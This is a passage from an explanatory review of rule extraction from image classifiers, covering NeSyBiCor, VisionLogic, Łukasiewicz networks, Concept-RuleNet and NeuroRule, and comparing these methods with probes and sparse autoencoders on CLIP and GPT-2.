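Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyBiCor with VGG16 on six small sets of classes. For every training image that a program classified, they checked whether the conditions that led to the answer included an unwanted concept and, if not, whether they included a wanted one. Each cell below gives the figures before and after retraining, in that order. Accuracy is measured for the rules.

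| Classes | Unwanted | Wanted | Accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% → 0% | 82% → 60% | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 23 → 6 |
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 47% → 95% | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 10 → 4 |
| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 47% → 29% | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 27 → 6 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 33% → 53% | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.74 | 41 → 11 |
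| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% → 1% | 57% → 99% | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.86 | 23 → 9 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% → 29% | 30% → 57% | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 51 → 24 |
| Average | 45% → 19% | 49% → 66% | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 29 → 10 |

The share of decisions that involve unwanted concepts fell on every set, by more than half on average, and the rules lost about two points of accuracy. In the program for desert roads and streets, the sky units disappeared. The only remaining condition in favour of a desert road is a unit named `ground1_road1`. Padalkar and colleagues would have preferred to call it "sand", but the annotated photographs did not support that name.

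The results are uneven. When the set included kitchens, almost half of the decisions still involved walls, floors or cabinets, and the rules lost eight points of accuracy. For desert roads and highways, decisions based on wanted concepts also became rarer.

Part of the fall may come from shorter programs rather than from the choice of concepts. The programs shrank by about 65%, and a decision that depends on fewer conditions has fewer chances to include an unwanted one. Elite BackProp also shortens programs, without using a list of concepts. Measuring the unwanted share after retraining with Elite BackProp would show how much of the fall comes from brevity alone, but Padalkar and colleagues don't make this comparison. The rise in wanted concepts also results partly from how decisions are counted. A decision that used both sky and ground counted as unwanted before retraining and counts as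 wanted once the sky condition is gone, even if the ground condition is the same.

The table also leaves out the accuracy of the retrained networks, but the limits on fidelity give some idea of it. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the new rules have an accuracy of 93% and a fidelity of 88%. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on these two classes with the same settings, and its accuracy was 97%. That network would have to agree with such rules on at least 90% of the images, so the 88% presumably refers to the retrained network, whose accuracy can then be at most 95%. The same calculation for desert roads, forest roads and streets gives at most 93%, compared with 96% in the NeSyFOLD experiments. Retraining seems to have made these two networks slightly less accurate while the rules extracted from them became slightly better.

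### What this intervention can show

NeSyBiCor provides evidence that the extracted program changes when the filters change. Someone can read a program, object to a unit, retrain the network and usually get a program with fewer units of that kind, which is useful to anyone who plans to deploy the extracted model. The result also suggests that the labels have some connection to what the filters do, since retraining based on the old labels shifts the new ones in the intended direction. But the loss acts on the position of a filter's responses, and the labelling step uses the same positions to assign labels, so the loss and the labels are not independent.

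In a short workshop version of the paper, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues conclude from the new programs that few or none of the filters still represent sky or buildings, and that this corrects the network's bias. But the program for desert roads and streets contains only 4 of the 512 filters. The similarity loss applies to all 512, so the others may well have changed too, but the published results describe only the filters that appear in the rules. The network's own last layers take input from all 512 filters, so they could still use the sky.

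Retraining is also the wrong way to find out how the original network made its decisions, because it gives the network 50 epochs to find a substitute for whatever it loses. If accuracy holds up, as it did for desert roads and streets, the sky was not necessary for the task, but the original network may still have used it. In the journal version, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025) warn that marking "bed" as unwanted for bedrooms could lower accuracy, because there might be no other feature to take its place. Such a drop would be evidence about photographs of bedrooms, but much weaker evidence about the network before retraining.

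They also suggest that a corrected network may do better on photographs from other sources, taken in different weather or from a different angle, and that this could involve a trade-off with accuracy on the present test images. They did not test this. One way to do so would be to replace the sky in photographs of desert roads and streets, then run the original and retrained networks, each with its own last layers, on the edited photographs. If the original network made many more mistakes than before, that would support the claim that the rule with `sky1` describes that network. If the retrained network made fewer mistakes than the original, that would suggest NeSyBiCor had changed the network as well as the program extracted from it.

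## What other ways are there to get rules from a network?

NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT base the conditions in their rules on units of a vision network, and their most accurate programs come from networks that Padalkar and his co-authors trained for this purpose. Other researchers apply thresholds to a network's neurons without changing its weights, or build networks whose units are logical operations. Some have a language model write the rules, and some search for rules that reproduce a network's answers without examining its internals.

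### Rules over the neurons of an untouched network

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, extract rules from the last activations before the class scores, though the same steps could start from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They keep the network's weights fixed and replace only the final decision layer. In the original network, that layer computes the score of class *c* as

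```
score(c) = Σ_j W(c,j) · z(j) + b(c)
```

where z(j) is the activation of neuron *j*. The product W(c,j) · z(j) is exactly what the neuron contributes to the class. No such simple product exists for NeSyFOLD's filters, because VGG16 has several layers between them and the class scores.

A predicate is true when its neuron's activation reaches a threshold. In networks that also produce meaningful negative activations, each neuron gets two predicates, one for high values and one for low. A vision transformer with 768 final activations therefore has 1,536 predicates.

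In a February 2026 revision, Geng and colleagues learn the thresholds. Each threshold starts at the 80th percentile of the neuron's activations on images where the neuron is among the three largest contributors. Training then adjusts it so that a linear layer on top of the predicates reproduces the frozen network's class probabilities. As in ERIC, the target is the network's answer, not the correct label. But the statistics for each class come only from training images that the network classified correctly, so the rules contain little information about its mistakes.

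To write the rules, Geng and colleagues record which predicates are on and off for each of these images. Every distinct pattern becomes one clause, and "or" joins the clauses of a class. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. With three predicates and two observed patterns, the rule for foxes might be

```
fox if (p1 and p2 and not p3) or (p1 and not p2 and not p3)
```

With more than a thousand predicates, a new image will almost never match a recorded pattern exactly. VisionLogic instead ranks the predicates for each class by how often they appear in the clauses, with the most frequent first. To classify a new image, it averages the ranks of the predicates that are on in that image and picks the class with the lowest average. Suppose two predicates are on, with ranks 1 and 3 for foxes and 2 and 40 for churches. The averages are 2 and 21, so the answer is "fox".

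### How well the ranks reproduce ImageNet classifiers

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, has results for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.

| Network | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of rules | Fidelity | Images covered | Predicates per explanation |
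|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81% | 58% | 62% | 83% | 9 |
| ConvNeXt | 84% | 67% | 72% | 84% | 34 |
| ViT | 81% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 43 |
| Swin | 81% | 65% | 70% | 89% | 54 |

The rules lose 16 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. NeSyFOLD with ordinary training lost 28 points on ten kinds of room and 23 on 43 traffic signs, so VisionLogic does well for a task with 1,000 classes. This is probably partly because it starts one step from the answer, where the network has already mostly separated the classes. Geng and colleagues also report a top-5 accuracy of over 90%, meaning that the correct class is among the five ranked highest, but only for images that the rules cover. Over all images, top-5 accuracy is 78–81%, compared with 95–97% for the networks.

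It is doubtful that the classifier consists of rules. Dividing by the number of active predicates doesn't change which class wins, because that number is the same for every class. Without the division, each class's score is a sum of ranks, so the method is a linear classifier on zeros and ones. For ViT, it has 1,465 usable predicates and 1,000 classes, and so up to about 1.5 million ranks, while the layer it replaces has 769,000 weights and constants. The explanation of a single image is much shorter, but a reader can't inspect the whole classifier the way they can inspect a NeSyViT program with 14 conditions.

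The way the revised method learns its thresholds also doesn't match the way it uses them. Geng and colleagues argue that the average rank is equivalent to a linear layer whose weights are inverse ranks, but a small example contradicts this. If two active predicates have ranks 1 and 10 for foxes and 3 and 4 for wolves, the average rank favours wolves (3.5 against 5.5), while the sum of the inverse ranks favours foxes (1.1 against 0.58).

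### Covering up parts of the image

VisionLogic's main advantage over NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT is that Geng and colleagues test what turns a predicate on. They start with a large box in the image, fill it with random noise and check that the predicate turns off. They then shrink the box until the predicate turns back on, repeat the search several times and keep the smallest box that still turns it off. As a second check, they fill everything outside the box with noise and see whether the predicate stays on. They can also use a segmentation program to trim the box to an object's outline and then run the test again.

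These tests found clear examples of polysemantic units. One ResNet predicate, number 1878, responds both to foxes' ears and to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Number 489 responds to the beaks of several bird species. When the researchers moved a fox's ears elsewhere in the image, the predicate for ears stayed on. A predicate for squirrels' tails turned off when they moved the tail, so it depended on position as well as content.

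The predicates that ranked first for a class often behaved differently. For churches, covering any single part of the building left the top predicate on, and only covering the whole church turned it off. Such predicates were also less likely to appear in several classes. A unit that detects the class itself would be expected to behave this way, which supports the suspicion that some of NeSyViT's units also detect whole classes.

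The noise test shows that a region matters to a predicate, but people still have to name what is in the region. The test also needs a control that covers an equally large area elsewhere, as does erasing a bed from a photograph. Geng and colleagues report that blurring often works better than noise.

The same predicates can help trace errors. In one example, ResNet recognised a jay while predicates 669, 844 and 489 were active. After an attack that made small, calculated changes to the pixels, 844 and 489 were still active, but so was 1220, and ResNet classified the image as "tray". In 1,000 successful attacks of this kind, the main cause for ResNet was newly active predicates (623 cases), while for ViT it was more often the loss of the correct class's top predicates (653 cases).

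Geng and colleagues also ran a study with 465 participants who passed screening. The participants looked at example images with explanations, then predicted the network's answers for new images without explanations. The tasks included telling huskies from wolves and kit foxes from red foxes. VisionLogic's explanations helped more than those of two earlier concept-based methods. Because the explanations were highlighted regions, the study supports the concepts but provides little evidence about whether people can use the rules.

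### Networks built to be read as logic

VisionLogic has to approximate because ordinary neurons do not compute "and" and "or". Another option is to train a network whose units do, for example by using neural DNF layers, which researchers were using by 2023. Baugh and colleagues later worked on turning these layers' soft "and" and "or" units into strict rules.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) combine convolutional features with a sparse oblique tree. Each branching point of an oblique tree tests whether a weighted sum of features, rather than a single feature, exceeds a threshold. In a sparse tree, most of the weights are zero. Such a tree could solve the earlier example with desks and sofas in one step, because "desk norm minus sofa norm is above 0" is a single test on continuous values. The drawback is that each condition is a small calculation instead of a word.

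*LogicCBMs* (2025) describes a logic layer for concept-bottleneck models. Each unit of the layer receives a pair of concepts, such as "red wing" and "long beak", and applies a range of logical operations that accept degrees of truth. The weight given to each operation is learned during training. A final linear layer then scores each class with a weighted sum of the units' results, so the model combines expressions such as "red wing and not long beak" by addition rather than by a logical rule. Because the operations accept degrees of truth, they can pass on the small differences in concept values that cause concept leakage.

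### When a Łukasiewicz network can be read exactly

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, makes a stronger claim, that the extracted formula is an exact reading of the network and not an approximation. The method uses a logic named after Jan Łukasiewicz, in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

```
not x     =  1 − x
x and y   =  max(0, x + y − 1)
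x or y    =  min(1, x + y)
```

They agree with ordinary logic on the values 0 and 1. Between those values they can give surprising results. For example, joining two statements that each have a truth value of 0.5 with "and" gives 0.

The neurons add up their weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, then cut the result off at 0 and 1. A neuron with two inputs, both with weight 1, and a bias of −1 computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is "x and y". With a bias of 0, it computes "x or y". A weight of −1 negates an input. In general, a neuron with *p* weights of 1 and *n* weights of −1 is

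```
an "and" of its inputs   if the bias is 1 − p
an "or" of its inputs    if the bias is n
```

The reading is exact if every neuron's bias is one of these two values and every weight in the network has reached −1, 0 or 1. Integer weights alone are not enough. For example, a neuron with three inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −1 meets the condition on weights but not the one on biases. When its inputs are 0 or 1, it computes "at least 2 of 3", the kind of rule that KBANN's algorithm extracted in the 1990s.

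Leandro's method replaces such a neuron with the most similar tree of two-input operations, for example "(x or y) and z". That formula is wrong for one of the eight possible inputs, when x and y are 1 and z is 0. Łukasiewicz logic has an exact formula for the neuron, but this method does not find it.

Leandro also adds shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The neuron that joins the two paths always has two weights of 1, so it is an exact "and" if its bias is −1 and an exact "or" if its bias is 0. This holds only for the joining neurons. If the bypassed layer can't be read exactly, its part of the formula is an approximation.

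Training seldom satisfies both conditions. Two of the three training methods always produce integer weights, but their neurons usually need the approximate replacement. The third, a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, reaches integers in some runs and not in others: all ten on one dataset and none of ten on another. In all the experiments, Leandro counts only one formula as fully exact. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial task about robots described by six attributes:

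```
class 1 if not (octagonal body or blue jacket)
```

The formula is 97.2% accurate, while the average over ten runs of the same method is 71.4%. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the test labels, but the benchmark adds noise only to the training labels. The true rule also accepts any robot that has a green jacket and holds a sword, and the formula rejects those with an octagonal body. These are 12 of the 432 possible robots, which accounts for the 2.8%. The formula describes the network exactly, so the network itself has learned a slightly wrong rule.

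The other results are weaker. The largest of the six tables has 9,898 training records about mushrooms, and all three methods scored between 66% and 67% on it. A single rule about smell classifies more than 98% of those mushrooms correctly. Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease with an accuracy of 85% on 61 patients. This conflicts with the paper's averages, in which the same training method scored 60.0% with a standard deviation of zero over ten runs.

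None of the experiments used images or started from a network that someone else had trained. A doctor can use an exact reading to see what this particular network computes, but not to explain an existing classifier whose weights are not integers.

### Rules that a language model writes

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses other AI models to supply both the symbols and the rules. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, lists what it detects in a sample of training images from each class. The language model GPT-4o-mini turns these lists into symbols and joins up to three symbols into a rule. It also rates how plausible each rule is, and the system keeps the rules rated above 0.7.

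To classify a new image, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each symbol. The probability of "yes" is the symbol's score. A rule is only as strong as its weakest symbol, and a class gets the score of its strongest rule. The final score is

```
final score = (1 − λ) · score from the black box + λ · score from the rules
```

where the black box is a vision-language model that classifies the image directly, and λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on the dataset. In one example, the black box gives the correct type of blood cell a score of 0.48 and the rules give it 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the final score is about 0.72.

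Showing the system real images keeps many irrelevant symbols out of the rules. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, gave its language model only the class names. For satellite photographs of dense housing, the model generated the symbol "high-demand for housing", which no photograph can show. For one type of blood cell, it generated an allergic response.

Sinha and colleagues tested the system on five image datasets with three vision-language models. Adding the rules raised accuracy by 1 to 38 percentage points over the black box alone, but often from a very low level. The best accuracy on blood cells was 19%. On one set of satellite photographs, accuracy rose from 41% to 57% with one model and from 65% to 69% with another. All nine accuracies in the main comparison on that set are multiples of 1/75, which suggests a test set of about 75 images, so the four-point gain would mean three more photographs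 classified correctly.

Concept-RuleNet's rules do not explain how any trained network classifies images. GPT-4o-mini writes them from its general knowledge and the lists of concepts, and the system neither reads a network's internal units nor checks the rules against the black box's decisions. Even when the same vision-language model classifies the image and answers the questions about each symbol, it may have classified the image on other grounds. The black box can also override the rules in the weighted sum, and the user then gets a reason that supports a different answer from the one the system gave.

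Sinha and colleagues also tried a medical model, LLaVA-Med, for the yes-or-no questions, so the symbols came from a different network. The accuracy they reported rose in only one of six comparisons, from 49% to 66% on skin images, and fell in the other five, yet they conclude that the model improved results on both medical datasets.

### Rules distilled from a network's behaviour

TREPAN showed in the 1990s that one can learn rules from a network's outputs alone. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm. (A rule-extraction system from 1995 has the same name.) The algorithm starts with 100 rule sets, recombines and randomly changes them over 200 generations, and favours those that agree most often with the network. Each condition in a rule compares an input feature with a number or another feature. All rules whose conditions hold cast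 weighted votes, and a default rule applies if there are none.

The networks are small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and the data are three clinical tables with two classes each. For each table, Kodavanti and colleagues trained the network on records with typical values and set aside those with extreme values for a separate test. On typical records, the rules' accuracy ranged from one percentage point above the network's to five points below it.

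The rules became much shorter when the algorithm also had to minimise the number of conditions. For breast cancer, in the split that treats the middle 80% of the data as typical, the average fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, and accuracy stayed at 94.7%. The network was right on all the typical test records, so the rules' fidelity was also 94.7%. But one or two conditions can hardly describe what a network with two hidden layers does. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules from the correct labels, without the network, and these were 95.3% accurate with three conditions, so the agreement may mainly show that this task is easy.

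On extreme records, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. In the same breast cancer split, the longer rules scored 90.9% and the network 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules capture general principles. But the rules fail as an explanation of the network here, because the two must disagree on at least 15% of these records. A doctor who used the rules to predict the network's answers would miss many of its errors in the unusual cases where a warning is most useful. The search optimises fidelity, but the paper reports only accuracy on the test data.

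In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the training data were no longer available. They generated random inputs, recorded the network's outputs and evolved rules from those. These rules were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate on typical breast cancer records than rules evolved on real inputs. The researchers suggest that the network behaves oddly where it had little training data and that the rules copied this behavior. If so, the less accurate rules may be more faithful to the network, but confirming this would require measuring their fidelity.

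NeuroRule needs input features with names, so it can't yet give useful rules for photographs. Kodavanti and colleagues leave images to future work.

The table compares the four systems with published test results.

| System | Is the network left untouched? | Source of symbols | Form of rule | Largest task | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues | Yes, apart from the final layer | Thresholded neurons | On/off patterns joined by "or"; average ranks decide | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 16–23 points |
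| Łukasiewicz networks, Leandro | No, built for the purpose | Input features | Formula with degrees of truth | Mushroom table, 9,898 training records | No original network to compare with |
| Concept-RuleNet, Sinha and colleagues | Yes, but the rules are not about it | Vision-language and language models | Up to three symbols joined by "and", plus a black-box score | Five image datasets, including blood cells and satellite photographs | None; gains of 1–38 points |
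| NeuroRule, Kodavanti and colleagues | Yes | Input features | If-then rules with weighted votes | Three clinical tables, two classes each | From a gain of 1 point to a loss of 5 on typical records |

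## How does rule extraction compare with probing and sparse autoencoders?

Suppose a vision transformer classifies a photograph as a bathroom, and someone asks what in the network led to that classification. Rule extraction, probing and sparse autoencoders give quite different kinds of answer. In the table below, the rule extraction example comes from a program for classifying bathrooms and bedrooms in the appendix of Padalkar and Gupta's preprint, and the other two examples are invented.

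| Method | Answer for one photograph |
|---|---|
| Rule extraction (NeSyViT) | The class is "bathroom" because the unit `bathroom_tiles1_shower_screen1` is on |
| Probing | A classifier trained on the activations of layer 11 gives a probability of 96% that the image shows a bathtub |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features 873, 10,412 and several hundred others are active; the images that activate feature 10,412 most strongly show bathtubs |

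Rule extraction produces rules that include the predicted class, but it requires retraining the transformer. Probing and sparse autoencoders describe the original transformer, but they don't show how its representations lead to the predicted class.

The first answer also depends on which other classes the network has to tell apart. The bathroom rule requires `toilet1` in Padalkar and Gupta's program for five kinds of room, but `shower_screen1_mirror1` in their program for ten kinds. Each program comes from a separately trained network, so a rule from one may not hold for another.

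### What a probe shows

To build a probe for bathtubs, a researcher collects photographs with and without bathtubs and runs them through the frozen network. If *h* is the last state of the CLS token, the usual linear probe is

```
probability of a bathtub = sigmoid( w · h + b )
```

A unit in NeSyViT's concept layer has exactly the same formula as the probe, but *w* and *b* get their values differently. For the probe, a person decides in advance that it is about bathtubs, supplies the labels, and fits *w* and *b* to them while the network stays fixed. NeSyViT fits its units to the classes, changes the network at the same time, and names the units at the end. It is therefore easy to measure how well a probe's name fits by counting the probe's errors on new labelled photographs. One could check a NeSyViT unit in the same way, by treating it as a finished probe for the concept in its name.

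Sawant and Krejčí note that a successful probe does not show how the network uses the information the probe detects. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet probably still represents windows after fine-tuning to separate bathrooms from bedrooms, so a probe for windows may succeed even if windows never affect the predicted class.

A rule shows how several units combine into a class, which is part of what a probe leaves out. But the rule describes how the new decision layer combines them, and the transformer's original classification head may have weighted the same information quite differently.

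A second weakness of probes is that a flexible one can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. For probes of language models, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which was the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising which word has which label. If it scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, the first score is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

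A similar control for images could assign a random yes or no to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even a linear probe might do well on it, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can separate almost any random division of 1,000 points. It could therefore also separate the yes classes from the no classes if the images of each class lie close together. Similarly, a probe for bathtubs could succeed by detecting bathrooms. Testing it on images of bathrooms with and without a visible bathtub would reveal this, and the same test would work for a predicate in a rule.

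### Two training objectives

A probe can detect only features the researcher chose to look for, while sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's features without a predefined list.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained one called PatchSAE on CLIP. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that learned to match pictures with their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with texts such as "a photo of a bathroom" and picking the closest. The image network is a vision transformer with 768 numbers per token. Leaving out constants, PatchSAE turns the activations *z* of one token into features and back again:

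```
features(z) = ReLU( E · z )

loss = ‖ D · features(z) − z ‖² + λ · Σ_j features_j(z)
```

E and D are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active.

A small example shows why this can yield more features than dimensions. Suppose a token's activations are just two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together reconstruct the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third reconstructs them alone with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the third direction if activations like these are common. The penalty also makes the reconstruction fall slightly short, because with λ = 1 the loss is lowest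 when the third feature has a strength of 4.5.

Padalkar and Gupta describe their concept layer as "inspired by Sparse Autoencoders" and cite a 2011 text by Andrew Ng. The table compares the layer with PatchSAE.

| | PatchSAE | NeSyViT's concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer during training | Frozen | Retrained |
| Labels used | None | The class of each image |
| Input | Every token of one layer | The last CLS state |
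| Number of units | 49,152 for 768 dimensions | 128 for 768 dimensions |
| Values | 0 or any positive number | Close to 0 or 1 |
| What lowers the loss | Accurate reconstruction with little activity | Similar outputs within a class, different outputs between classes, little activity |

NeSyViT takes only the L1 penalty from sparse autoencoders, not the reconstruction term. An autoencoder's features are evidence about the network it was trained on because the autoencoder has to reconstruct that network's activations. If a transformer represents windows, an autoencoder that ignores them will reconstruct its activations less accurately. In NeSyViT, ignoring windows increases the loss only if they help to separate the classes, so the lack of a unit that responds to windows isn't evidence that the original transformer ignored them.

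The number of units matters too. PatchSAE has 64 features for every dimension, which leaves room for the many features a network can store at once. NeSyViT has one unit for every six dimensions, so most features can't have their own unit. Padalkar and Gupta write that the layer lets the information in the CLS token "be disentangled into a small set of active neurons", but none of their three loss terms rewards a unit for representing a single concept. One would expect such a layer to have units that respond to mixtures of concepts, as two units did with kitchen objects.

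### What autoencoders have found in vision transformers

An autoencoder also loses information. When Lim and colleagues replaced the output of the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers with PatchSAE's reconstruction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. This drop of 3.4 percentage points is much smaller than the 16 to 23 points lost with VisionLogic's rules on the same dataset, and it shows that the features retain most of the information CLIP needs. But the reconstruction still feeds 768 numbers per token into the rest of the transformer, so it is not a shorter account of how CLIP classifies images.

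To find out which features matter for a class, Lim and colleagues counted how many patches in that class's images activated each feature. Switching off the features with the highest counts reduced accuracy sharply, whereas switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number was large. Accuracy also rose steadily as they switched on more of a class's top features and left all others off. This second result is less convincing because, if they chose the features using the true class of each test image, as the description suggests, then keeping only the bathroom features for a photograph of a bathroom gives away part of the answer.

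Lim and colleagues also compared CLIP before and after adapting it to new tasks with MaPLe, a method that adds a few trainable tokens and leaves the weights frozen. On a dataset of flowers, accuracy on the classes used for adaptation rose from 56% to 88%, but an average of about 10.8 top features per class stayed at the top and only 0.01 moved in or out. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing concepts map to classes. The clearest exception was a set of satellite photographs, where an average of 4.1 features per class became highly active and 0.5 stopped being so.

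This evidence is limited because PatchSAE learned its features from CLIP before adaptation. A concept that arose during adaptation would have no feature of its own and could appear only as a mixture of old ones. Still, if adaptation mostly changes the mapping from concepts to classes, a list of active features leaves out an important part of the explanation. A rule describes this kind of mapping. The finding about MaPLe may not hold for NeSyViT, however, because retraining all the weights can change the concepts too.

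Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on every layer of a CLIP model with larger patches. Between 300 and 700 features, about 1% of the total, were typically active for a single patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2, a small language model. Someone reading the full description of one bathroom photograph would therefore have to go through hundreds of features for each of its 49 patches, whereas NeSyViT's rule for the same photograph may have one condition.

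Joseph and colleagues then tested what the features do by setting one at a time to a very high value in all patches and measuring how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 had a strong, focused effect. About 100 could shift all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". The remaining features may still matter. Joseph and colleagues point out that some might work only together with others, or that such extreme values may push the network outside its normal range.

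They report that features give access to more than ten times as many concepts as neurons do. In samples of a quarter of each, about 12,300 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and 192 neurons reached about 50. The autoencoder used 64 times as many units to reach 11 times as many words, so the average feature in the sample reached fewer words than the average neuron. The advantage therefore comes from the size of the dictionary.

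Features did better than neurons in another experiment, which resembles what NeSyBiCor tries to do by retraining. CLIP's classification of celebrities in photographs as male or female depends partly on whether they have blond hair. Joseph and colleagues found the features that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy for the combination of gender and hair colour with the most errors rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Doing the same with the original neurons brought almost no improvement.

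The gain was smaller for birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, where accuracy in the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points, accuracy in the worst group reached 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds.

They also tested pictures with misleading words on them, such as a photograph of another object with the word "tiger" across it. Switching off 495 features that respond to writing raised accuracy on three sets of such pictures from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 points. An existing defence that adds a learned token to the text did slightly better on the first set (73%) and the third (83%) but slightly worse on the second (66%).

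These experiments intervene in a network whose weights have not changed and measure the network's own answers. Padalkar and his co-authors provide no such evidence for their rules. The autoencoder learns without labels, but the experiments need them, because Joseph and colleagues had to know which people were blond to pick the features to switch off. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to adjust CLIP's CLS token with autoencoder features and no labels. The method raised accuracy on all three datasets tried with a larger CLIP model, though by less than with a smaller one.

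### Do autoencoder features beat plain probes?

If autoencoder features are close to the concepts a network uses, they should make concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as determining whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the last token's activations through an existing sparse autoencoder. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on those. For comparison, they trained five standard classifiers directly on the activations. They then asked whether a researcher who could choose from all these methods would do better than one who had only the standard five. In both cases, they chose the method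 using validation data, so a lucky result on the test set could not affect the choice.

With plenty of data, the researcher with autoencoders chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the one without them. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the features to help more when data were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong, but they found no average improvement in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, autoencoder probes often generalised worse than plain ones.

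In one failure, an automatic method labelled a feature as responding to "mentions of living rooms". The feature detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label fit the texts that people had looked at but was too broad for others. A predicate such as `bed1` could fail in the same way on photographs from another country or another camera. Another feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

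Some earlier results favoured autoencoders. A group at Anthropic reported that autoencoders had a slight advantage on one dataset when the probe used each feature's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the autoencoder's share of wins over a standard probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the standard probe a sensible way to combine tokens. Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes on binarised features beat standard probes at safety-related tasks, but they compared probes that used all tokens with probes that used only one. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant benefit from binarising the features.

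Some apparent successes also turned out not to need an autoencoder. One feature led researchers to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical, and another led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a dataset usually end with a full stop while the human ones often end with a space. A plain probe led to both discoveries as well, although the grammar feature was more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences.

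Kantamneni and colleagues call their study one data point and do not reject autoencoders as a whole. Their experiments concern known concepts in language models, for which a person can supply labels and train a probe directly. The results are weaker evidence about finding concepts that nobody has thought of. For rule extraction, they suggest that replacing a network's units with autoencoder features would probably not make the rules more accurate. The replacement would therefore be justified only if the features are easier to name and closer to the original network.

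### Rules over autoencoder features

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) combines autoencoders with rules to study GPT-2 small. The rules specify when a feature becomes active, so they describe part of the network without changing or replacing it.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which decides which earlier tokens to take information from. Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head. For the input, they used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features. Each rule states which input features switch an output feature on or off, and it has one of three forms:

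| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | If a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", promote "English" |
| Absence | If "Montreal" appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", suppress "English" |
| Counting | Respond only if a word such as "games" appears often enough |

The first two types follow from two scores, which come directly from the head's weights:

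```
attention score(q, k) = d_q · W_Q · W_K · d_k
value score(k)        = d_k · W_V · u
```

(The formulas omit transposes.) Here d_q is the direction of an input feature at the current token, d_k is the direction of an input feature at an earlier token, and u is the direction of the output feature. The attention score measures how strongly feature *q* makes the head attend to tokens with feature *k*. The value score measures how much *k* contributes to the output feature. If both scores are high, the pair makes a skip-gram rule. If the attention score is high but the value score is low or negative, the pair makes an absence rule.

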